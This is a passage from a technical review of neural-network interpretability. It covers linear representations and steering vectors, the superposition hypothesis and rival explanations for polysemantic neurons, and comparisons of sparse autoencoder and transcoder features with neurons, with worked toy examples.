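These networks refute the strong form as a claim about neural networks in general, because the length of a vector also carries meaning in them. Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be mathematically linear, it would be "back to the drawing board". The networks are weaker evidence about language models, because Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and their task, repeating things in order, suits a code that must be decoded in order.

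### One steering vector, four behaviors

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, looked for counterexamples in common language models, using ordinary steering goals. Hewitt trained the steering vectors by gradient descent instead of computing them from averages. The training objective favors vectors that make the wanted responses more likely. It also includes a KL penalty, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and normally keeps a steered model's predictions close to its usual ones.

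One of the four tasks was to write responses that a language model would judge negative in sentiment. The inputs included a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work but switched because ordinary responses already tend to be a bit positive.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one vector v along with four lengths. Adding v at the first length steered the model towards only the first task, adding it at the second length steered it towards only the second, and so on. Changing the length changed which task the model was steered towards, rather than how strongly it showed the same behavior.

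In the second experiment, Hewitt tested addition by training two vectors, each of which steered the model toward its own task. Their sum steered the model toward a third, unrelated task instead of the expected mixture of the first two.

Neither result requires an exotic mechanism. Suppose r is the reading along v, and a later layer computes

ReLU(r − 1) − 2 × ReLU(r − 2) + ReLU(r − 3)

This is 1 when r = 2, and 0 when r is at most 1 or at least 3. Three more neurons with thresholds at 3, 4 and 5 would respond at r = 4, so the two lengths could trigger different behaviors. The output for two vectors together can also differ from the sum of their separate outputs. If r₁ and r₂ are the readings along two vectors, the neurons ReLU(r₁ − r₂), ReLU(r₂ − r₁) and ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) output (1, 0, 0) for the first vector, (0, 1, 0) for the second and (0, 0, 1) for both together.

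A transformer can represent a property as something other than a single direction, even though each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that a vector added at one layer changes the input to all the later layers, which respond nonlinearly, so the final change need not be a simple function of the added vector.

One objection is that the vector was optimized by gradient descent to have this strange property. It may push the model into states the model never reaches by itself, while the features the model normally uses still add and scale. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this objection some support by showing that many different vectors at one layer can have indistinguishable effects on behavior. A vector's success at steering therefore does not show how the model itself encodes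 the property.

Hewitt disagrees that the trained vectors are less natural. Averages of activations are odd objects in such a high-dimensional space, and Hewitt sees no reason to consider them, or directions from sparse autoencoders, better candidates for features. Trained vectors also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

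This is a good argument against treating successful steering as proof of a feature, since v would then count as four features at once. It is a weaker argument against the claim that the model's own features add and scale, because a vector can steer well even if the model doesn't use it. Settling that question would require checking whether ordinary text ever produces activations like the steered ones, much as Gupta and colleagues did for the gaps between weekdays.

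Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity in safety work. This objection doesn't depend entirely on specially trained vectors. Braun (2026) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works on average, but its effect varies across inputs and is unreliable for many behaviors.

### Regions instead of directions

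If the meaning of a direction can change with length, we might want a unit that accounts for the nonlinearity. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed the polytope in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. In the formula above, the neurons switch on at r = 1, 2 and 3, and the output follows a straight line between those points. With more dimensions, the switching points become boundaries that divide activation space into regions, which are the polytopes. Inside one polytope, the rest of a ReLU network is a single linear function plus a constant.

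Each polytope has a code with one digit per neuron, 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. Nearby polytopes tend to have similar codes and apply similar functions, so Black and colleagues expected them to have similar meanings.

They scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in an image classifier, and the classifier's answer changed to "cheetah" even though the direction stayed the same. They concluded that a direction needs a "distribution of validity", a range of activations within which it keeps its meaning. In a transformer, normalization undoes most of the effect of scaling the whole residual stream. Hewitt's experiment avoids this problem because adding a longer steering vector also changes the stream's direction.

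This account of the regions is mathematically exact for ReLU networks, though smooth nonlinearities need a softened version. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the regions don't show how meanings combine. With directions, a baseball article with footnotes is the sum of two vectors, and we can recognize both in other texts. With polytopes, the article falls in a third region, separate from those for plain baseball reports and academic papers. We could label that region "baseball articles with footnotes", but we couldn't tell from the label what it shares with the other two. Until someone solves this, polytopes are more useful for marking where a direction stops working than for replacing directions.

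### Making the claim testable

"Property P is a direction in this model" is too vague to test. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give two formal meanings of "linear representation" and prove that one connects to probing and the other to steering. A testable claim has to say which is meant, and also:

- the layer and token at which the direction applies, and the inputs that count as having or lacking the property
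- the range of lengths over which it applies, and what a longer vector should do within that range
- the other features that can be present without changing its meaning
- whether the model's own activations vary along it on ordinary text, or only an intervention puts them there

Srivastav's direction for switching from English to Chinese meets the first of these conditions, but the evidence comes from unusually large pushes. A stronger claim would be that each step along the direction, up to the usual distance between the two languages, makes a Chinese answer more likely, whatever the text is about. It would also say that the model's own activations move along the direction before it answers in Chinese. The claim would be false if the model started answering in French halfway along, or if the direction worked for news reports but not for recipes.

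## Why neurons mix properties: superposition and rival explanations

Something in training must have produced the neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, since nobody designed it. For several years, the usual explanation was the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network has more properties to encode than it has neurons, so the features overlap and each neuron serves several of them. The hypothesis is the main reason much of the field stopped using single neurons as the unit of analysis. In the autumn of 2026, some researchers argued that superposition doesn't explain why neurons mix properties.

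### The argument for superposition

The argument for superposition starts from the claim that useful properties outnumber neurons. A model predicts text better if it can recognize every town, chemical and programming library that people write about, and a layer has far fewer neurons than that. But the number of things a network can recognize is a poor guide to the number of features it needs, because it doesn't need a separate feature for each one. Thirty neurons that each encode only one yes-or-no property can distinguish over a billion combinations.

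The argument also assumes that each property is rarely present. Most texts don't mention the town of Rolla, for example. Researchers call a feature sparse if it is usually zero. Sparse features can overlap with little interference because they are seldom active at the same time. Two independent properties that each occur in one text in a thousand occur together in one text in a million.

Geometry provides the room. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A standard argument about randomly chosen directions shows that there is room for at least

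e^(dε²/4)

directions of which any two have a dot product between −ε and ε. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions. With ε = 0.15, which allows angles as small as 81 degrees, it is about ten billion.

Finally, the network must filter out the small overlaps between directions. If two directions have a dot product of 0.1, then when one feature is present, the reading for the other is 0.1 instead of 0, an error called interference. A neuron that computes ReLU(reading − 0.2) turns 0.1 into 0 and still outputs 0.8 when its feature is fully present. This filter works only if few features are present at once. With k features present in random directions in d dimensions, the interference on any one reading is typically about √(k/d). In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16 for 100 features and 0.49 for 1,000, which is too much for any threshold to remove reliably.

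If all of this holds, overlapping features let a network make better predictions. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a small network noisily simulating a much larger network where every feature has its own neuron.

### A network small enough to check

To see whether training ever finds such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model that uses no real text or images. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. Each number is usually 0 and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, with only m numbers, and then tries to recover the original:

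x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of these directions. The dot product for two different features is the interference between them. Training adjusts W and the constants b to reduce the squared error, counting errors on some features more than others.

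An example with three features in two dimensions shows how this works. The feature directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and b is 0. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5.

| Features present | Stored as | Before ReLU | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
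| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each feature is present at full strength with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead store two features perfectly and always guess the average, p, for the third, which gives an error of p(1 − p).

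| Probability that each feature is present | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with three features in a triangle | 0.00015 | 0.0165 | 0.5625 |
| Error with two features stored, one guessed | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The triangle is better whenever p is below one third.

The trained networks followed the same pattern. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and 5 dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, starting with the less important ones. At first it arranged them in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. Other settings produced triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. Elhage and colleagues describe the switch into superposition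 as a phase change. A version of the network without the ReLU stored only the five most important features, however rare they were.

A pentagon shows why the constants b matter. When five directions of length 1 are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours have a positive dot product of 0.31, so ReLU alone doesn't remove the interference. If each direction instead has length 1.2 and b is −0.45, a single feature at full strength comes back as 0.99 and its neighbours as 0. However, a feature at strength 0.3 also comes back as 0.

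The toy model shows that training can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and the result depends heavily on assumptions about the data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features. Real properties are often correlated. For example, a text about baseball is always about sport, so if the baseball direction slightly raises the reading for sport, the "interference" is correct.

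### Overlap in the stream and overlap among neurons

The toy model's features overlap in h, which has no nonlinearity of its own. That makes h more like a transformer's residual stream than like an MLP layer, and superposition in one of those two doesn't imply superposition in the other.

Some overlap in the residual stream is hard to avoid. Suppose an MLP layer has 1,024 neurons, each with a single, distinct meaning, and writes to a 256-dimensional stream. The 1,024 output vectors can't all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions, so the stream is in superposition even though every neuron is monosemantic.

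Superposition among neurons would mean a layer encodes more features than it has neurons. For example, suppose each property activates a different set of three neurons out of six. There are 20 such sets, so six neurons can encode 20 properties, and each neuron helps encode ten of them. If one property is present, the activations of its three neurons add up to 3. Any other set adds up to at most 2, so a threshold of 2.5 identifies the property. But if two properties that share no neurons are present together, all six neurons fire and all 20 properties pass the threshold.

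These neurons would be polysemantic, but polysemanticity is an observation about what neurons respond to, while superposition is one possible cause. The two-neuron layer for baseball and citations had mixed neurons with no superposition, because it encoded only two properties. Some computations also call for mixed neurons. A network can multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

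To do this, it needs some neurons that respond to the sum and others that respond to the difference. A neuron for the sum fires when either x or y is large, so a researcher who varied one number at a time might call it polysemantic. Yet the layer encodes only two quantities, and the neuron consistently responds to the sum.

### Linsefors: the stream, but not the neurons

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that typical transformers have something like superposition in the residual stream but not among their MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything in either place.

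Linsefors gives four reasons. First, superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Second, the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, as the example with 1,024 neurons and 256 dimensions suggests. Third, a network could perhaps correct the errors, but the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. The fourth reason is an empirical result from VPD, a method by the interpretability company Goodfire that splits a network's weights into simpler parts. In the MLP layers, VPD finds fewer active parts than there are neurons.

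The argument about noise is plausible because the two kinds of overlap would make each other worse. In the example with 20 properties, the six neurons would take their inputs from a stream that already contains interference, and any neuron that fired incorrectly would count towards ten properties. The result from VPD is more direct, but its count will be too low if VPD merges two computations into one part or misses rare ones.

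Toy models give mixed evidence about whether a network can compute with more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that computed the absolute values of features in superposition. A later toy model seemed to go further by computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* shows that this model got unintended help from its noisy residual stream, which mixed the inputs and so changed the training targets. The model's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when the researchers removed it.

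### Connections that only do harm

If features overlap in the residual stream, the connections between them have to overlap too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition. Some connections then exist only because two directions overlap, and these interference weights are either useless or make predictions worse. In an informal experiment, Olah and colleagues trained a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the strengths of the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

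In an Anthropic study from August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson found such weights in a language model they trained. The model is a one-layer transformer with 1,024 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. One route from input to output skips the layer. The current token's vector enters the residual stream, and the model compares it directly with an output vector for each possible next token. This gives one connection for each of the 16.8 million pairs of tokens. But the two sets of vectors contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set every connection separately.

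When the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the last token it reads is "IN" and the correct next token is "E". The strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. If training could have set this connection independently of the others, there would have been no reason for it to become so strong.

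To find out how common this is, Turner and colleagues rewrote the whole model as direct connections between tokens, positions, outputs and the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the MLP layer. This expanded the model's 2.9 million weights to about 331 million connections. They measured two things about a connection:

- its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions
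- its helpfulness, which is how much worse the predictions get when the researchers remove it

The connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmful but does little damage, because other parts of the model outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". More generally, the most effective connections are overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats, the unit researchers use for a language model's error, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

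However, 47.6% of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average. If that holds for all 331 million, the model has far more helpful connections than weights, as we would expect if it packs many computations into few weights.

This is good evidence for superposition in a trained transformer, although the model was tiny and its training error was still falling when training ended. It doesn't contradict Linsefors, because the direct route from "IN" to "utions" runs through the residual stream and involves no MLP neurons. Turner and colleagues replace the MLP neurons with the transcoder because earlier work found that such neurons tend to be polysemantic. They didn't test whether the neurons were in superposition. The study does count against the view that everything inside a trained network has a sensible purpose.

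### Mixing by accident

Two properties can also end up on the same neuron by chance, even in a layer with plenty of unused neurons. A network's weights are random before training, so every neuron already responds slightly to many things, and training strengthens the responses that happen to be useful. Suppose that 100 properties each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random. The expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

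(100 × 99 / 2) / 1,000 = 4.95

and the probability that no two properties share one is less than 1%.

Training will undo such an accident only if the accident does enough harm. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on both citations and Korean text. If no other neuron distinguishes them, later layers can't tell them apart, which causes frequent errors and creates strong training pressure to separate them. If the activation is instead 1 on citations and −1 on Korean text, later layers can use the sign to distinguish them, and a problem arises only when a text contains both and the activations cancel. If each property occurs independently in 1% of texts, both occur in one text in 10,000. The pressure to separate them is then weak, and random variation in training can easily outweigh it.

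The arrangement is the same as an antipodal pair in the toy model, but the cause is different. The toy model has no room to separate its features, while this layer has hundreds of unused neurons. A larger layer would make accidental sharing rarer, but even with 10,000 neurons instead of 1,000, the expected number of shared pairs is about 0.5.

### Cammarata's case that networks are already clean

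The broadest challenge to superposition is Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which argues that the field misread its best-known examples of mixed neurons and that most neurons in current models are understandable. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped gather the original evidence for superposition and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

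#### The car among the dogs

In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1 that spreads the car property across neurons that mainly detect dogs. They thought the network stored the property in a combination of these neurons so that later neurons could recover it, much as adding up three neurons that each respond to several properties picks out the phrase "social security".

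Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination. *Zoom In* showed only one circuit of this kind, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other published example. The essay instead attributes the pattern to ordinary generalization and composition. It also considers the field's standard examples of polysemantic neurons in vision models to be misreadings, including the best known, the cat-and-car neuron.

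If nothing later in the network uses the combination, the circuit is no longer evidence that the network stores features in such combinations for later use. The dog neurons are still polysemantic, though, since they also respond to cars. The varied images that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated remain evidence that the cat-and-car neuron responds to both cats and cars. The dispute is over why it does, and whether the two responses are as unrelated as they look.

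#### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied this classifier, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but added improvements that engineers have since developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable.

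If the old network mixed properties because it had too few neurons, a new network of the same size should have mixed them too. Cammarata concludes that the original design made the later layers learn badly, and that weak tools made them look even worse.

Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, we would instead expect a smaller network to pack the same detailed features into fewer neurons.

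These results make superposition an unlikely explanation for why neurons in InceptionV1's last layer mix properties, but they are weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into about 1,000 categories, and its last layer has 1,024 channels, so there was little reason to expect that layer to need many more properties than it has neurons. A language model has to handle everything people write about. The number of neurons is also only a rough measure of capacity, since a better design may let a network use the same neurons more efficiently.

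#### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to recursive generalization. In this account, a neuron starts with one pattern and spreads during training to related patterns, then to patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also responded to "diy", and later still to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might find no connection between its first pattern and its last. An early version of the idea appeared in *Multimodal Neurons*, and CLIP's neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip may be an example. Cammarata can now watch neurons develop during training. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret. They, too, were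 starting to respond to related patterns.

It is easy to invent a chain of associations after the fact. For example, we could connect cats to cars because eyes resemble headlights. Researchers can test such an explanation if they have copies of the network saved at different points in training. If "diy" links "iy" to "do it yourself", the neuron should start responding to "diy" earlier in training than to the full phrase.

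#### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata then turned to language models, where earlier results had been discouraging. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their scale, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata also started the OpenAI project that found good explanations for only 1.7% of neurons.

For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata's preliminary estimates are far higher. They count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles".

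| What the neuron pole does | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but warns against relying on the exact percentages. They depend on the layer, the weakest activation counted, and how properties are distinguished, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one property or two. Including weaker activations usually adds related topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

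The tools also make mistakes. The Titanic neuron often fires when the next word is "boat", but the tool used only the preceding words, so the neuron seemed to have unrelated functions. In the sets of neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and the figure covers only strong activations.

The audit's method matters more than these caveats suggest, because the two sides disagree about which jobs count as "related", and different procedures give different answers. *NeuronScope* counted more than two modes per neuron in a smaller Qwen3 model, though some of these were probably the same behaviour described twice.

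Counting poles separately also misses one kind of mixing. A neuron that is positive on citations and negative on Korean text responds to two unrelated properties, but each pole has only one meaning, so both would count as unmixed. This is a reasonable way to decide whether we can label a neuron's activations, but a poor test of superposition, because a layer in which every pole had its own meaning would encode twice as many features as it has neurons.

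Even if the figure fell from 90% to 70% under stricter rules, most neurons would still have one main job, which is far from the picture of 2023. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the essay, used a different meaning of "clean". It measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest to about 286,000 in the largest. Larger models are therefore harder to follow in at least one way, but this doesn't show that their neurons mix unrelated properties. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% figure.

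### Telling the explanations apart

Superposition, chance and recursive generalization could each explain some mixed neurons, even in the same network. But they lead to different predictions about any particular mixed neuron.

| What researchers could examine | Superposition | Chance | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the network saved during training | No chain of related steps between the properties | Slight responses to both properties near the start | One response grows out of another in related steps |
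| A smaller network trained on the same data | The same detailed properties with more overlap | More accidental sharing | Broader properties, such as all cars |
| A network with neurons to spare | No need for mixing | Some unrelated mixing remains | Narrower properties, still with related offshoots |
| The same network trained from other random weights | Often different unrelated partners | Different unrelated partners | Partners that are related each time |

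If a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, as it would under superposition, later parts of the network should recover individual properties from combinations of mixed neurons. An important test of superposition is therefore whether any later part of the network uses the dog neurons to detect cars.

Related properties in a neuron are only limited evidence for recursive generalization, because superposition could also produce them. When features are correlated, a network in superposition may do better if they overlap, because each is weak evidence for the other. Such a network could have a neuron that responds mainly to cars but also to garages, as Cammarata would expect. The order in which the neuron acquired its responses would be better evidence than their similarity.

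The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text would be a good test case. If it developed by recursive generalization, copies of the model saved during training should show how it extended from one kind of text to another. Brackets and colons might link citations to HTTP requests, for example, but it is hard to see what would link either to Korean. If the copies showed no links, the next step would be to train the same model with many more neurons. If superposition causes such combinations, they should disappear once the model has enough neurons, whereas a few should survive if they arise by chance.

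## Learned features compared with neurons

To find a direction with a probe, a researcher has to choose a property first and then collect texts labelled for it. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on a layer's activations, needs no labels and produces thousands of directions at once. In 2023 these learned features looked far easier to interpret than neurons. Later comparisons have been less one-sided, partly because researchers have got better at using neurons and partly because they have found problems with learned features.

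### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let *a* be a layer's activation vector at one token. The version that Bricken and colleagues used processes it in three steps.

1. An encoder computes a strength for each of m features: f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c). Here E is a matrix with one row per feature, and b and c are constants.
2. The resulting list f is the sparse code. It usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons, but most of them should be 0 on any one token.
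3. A decoder adds up the directions of the active features: â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b. Each direction dᵢ has length 1.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

loss = |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty used instead of a count of active features, because a count changes in jumps and has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The constant λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser code. Some later designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

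The penalty favours some directions over others. In the two-neuron layer from earlier, baseball text gave the activations (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary made of the two neuron axes can rebuild this vector with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only one feature, at strength 1. Both reconstructions are exact, so with λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.14 and 0.10, and training favours the baseball direction. Reducing its strength to 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.0975, so this kind of penalty also makes feature strengths slightly too low.

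A dictionary can hold more features than the layer has neurons. Suppose recipes give the activations (−1, 0), and the dictionary has directions for baseball, citations and recipes. Citation text, at (0.8, −0.6), has values of 0, 1 and −0.8 along these directions. ReLU sets the negative value to 0, so only the citation feature is active. But for a baseball-themed recipe, the baseball and recipe vectors add up to (−0.4, 0.8), and this simple encoder gives both features a value of 0.4 instead of 1.

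The method therefore assumes that each of the network's activation vectors is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength that is mostly zero and never negative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. The method also assumes that training for low error and few active features will recover those same directions, but it may not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A low training loss also doesn't show that the features are interpretable.

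Bricken and colleagues had first tried to build language models in which each neuron had a single meaning, by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the rest, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always has to guess between two tokens, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore predicts better with a polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

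### The comparison of 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model with 512 neurons. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, so they left both groups out of the comparison.

One of the authors then rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The ratings covered 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest, because a polysemantic neuron can look clean at the top of its range. A unit could get up to 14 points:

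- 3 for the rater's confidence in an interpretation
- 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it
- 3 for how well the tokens that the unit made more likely fitted it
- 3 for how specific it was

The median for features was 12. For neurons it was 0. Anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable to the researchers.

The gap is very large, and the choice of examples was fairer than in most work on neurons. But the result comes from one rater, who had helped develop the method, and from one tiny model. The model had only 512 neurons for text of every kind, so each neuron may have represented unusually many features.

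Features also scored higher than neurons in an automated test where Claude 2 explained each unit and simulated its activations. In another test, Claude used only the explanation to predict whether a unit would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Such scores depend heavily on the test. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the language model's weights, which destroys what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. When Claude predicted feature activations, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of them fired on only one particular token, which made them easy to explain but not very informative about the network. In the test on output tokens, the shuffled model's features scored only about 50%.

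Weighting the examples by how often they occur in ordinary text lowered many features' scores to near zero, while neurons' scores fell less. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all text, so even a few false positives greatly lower its label's score.

### Whether the features are just neurons

An autoencoder could do well by copying the layer's few interpretable neurons. To rule this out for their Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated them most. They found one neuron, and only one of its 20 examples contained Arabic script. Twenty-seven neurons contributed substantially to the feature's direction, and the neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of languages. For a feature that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, the best-matching neuron had a correlation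 of only 0.18.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the work on another one-layer model. Only 4% of the features in that model were well explained by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

In larger and newer models the answer is different, at least for transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a whole MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both its input weights and its output direction closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, 37% of features were neuron features, and they accounted for 83% of all feature activations. Early layers had hardly any.

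Some of this may come from the transcoder's task, since it is trained to imitate a layer of neurons and copying them is an obvious way to do that. Even so, the features a researcher examines in a late-layer transcoder will often be copies of neurons.

### Newer comparisons

In May 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracting interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model than the one-layer network studied in 2023. Others did similar work on GPT-4, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) mention in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

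In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to replace case studies with measurements. They tested Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on texts from five datasets, labeled by part of speech, named entity, news topic, emotion and encyclopedia category. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream after the last block, which are a weaker baseline than MLP neurons would be.

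They first took the 80 most active units for each class and checked how many were the same across classes. For parts of speech in Gemma, all four classes shared about 38% of the coordinates, compared with about 18% of the features in a dictionary of 16,000 features. The overlap was even lower in a dictionary of 65,000.

Their main measure asks how different a unit's activations are from one class to another. With k classes, it is

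separability = √((H(average of the k distributions) − average of their H's) / log₂ k)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The result is 0 if the unit behaves the same in every class and 1 if the classes never produce the same activation. Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 1 equally often on sports news, and 1 or 2 equally often on business news. The entropy is 1 bit for each class and 1.5 bits for the two together, so the separability is √0.5, or about 0.71.

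Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to erase one class from the model's predictions while leaving the others alone. Their own method weakens an activation in proportion to how likely it is to have come from the unwanted class. If 75% of the probability for a given value points to sports, the value shrinks to a quarter. They scored each erasure by the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the others. These are the results for Gemma with the dictionary of 65,000:

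| Dataset | Separability: coordinates | Separability: features | Erasure: coordinates | Erasure: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

Features do better than neurons in every row, but the separability score is biased in their favour. As written, the rule gives a 1 to any unit whose activations all fall in one class, so a feature that fired once in the whole dataset would count as perfect. A perfect score also doesn't mean that a unit has only one meaning. A unit that outputs 1 on citations and 2 on Korean text would score 1 on those two classes even though it responds to both.

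The erasure results are harder to explain away, but they depend on the method. With the gentle method in the table, features did better than coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons across the Gemma dictionaries. Simply setting the relevant units to zero gave features the advantage in only 19 of 40. In the distilled Llama model, the gentle method damaged the model's general predictions much more when applied to features than to coordinates. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, rose by between 1.3 and 7.1 with features and by at most 0.27 with coordinates.

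A comparison with real MLP neurons gives a closer result. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge can tell one unit's examples from another's. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but over the full range of activations the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores. Neurons also matched or beat transcoders in all eight comparisons on standard probing tasks.

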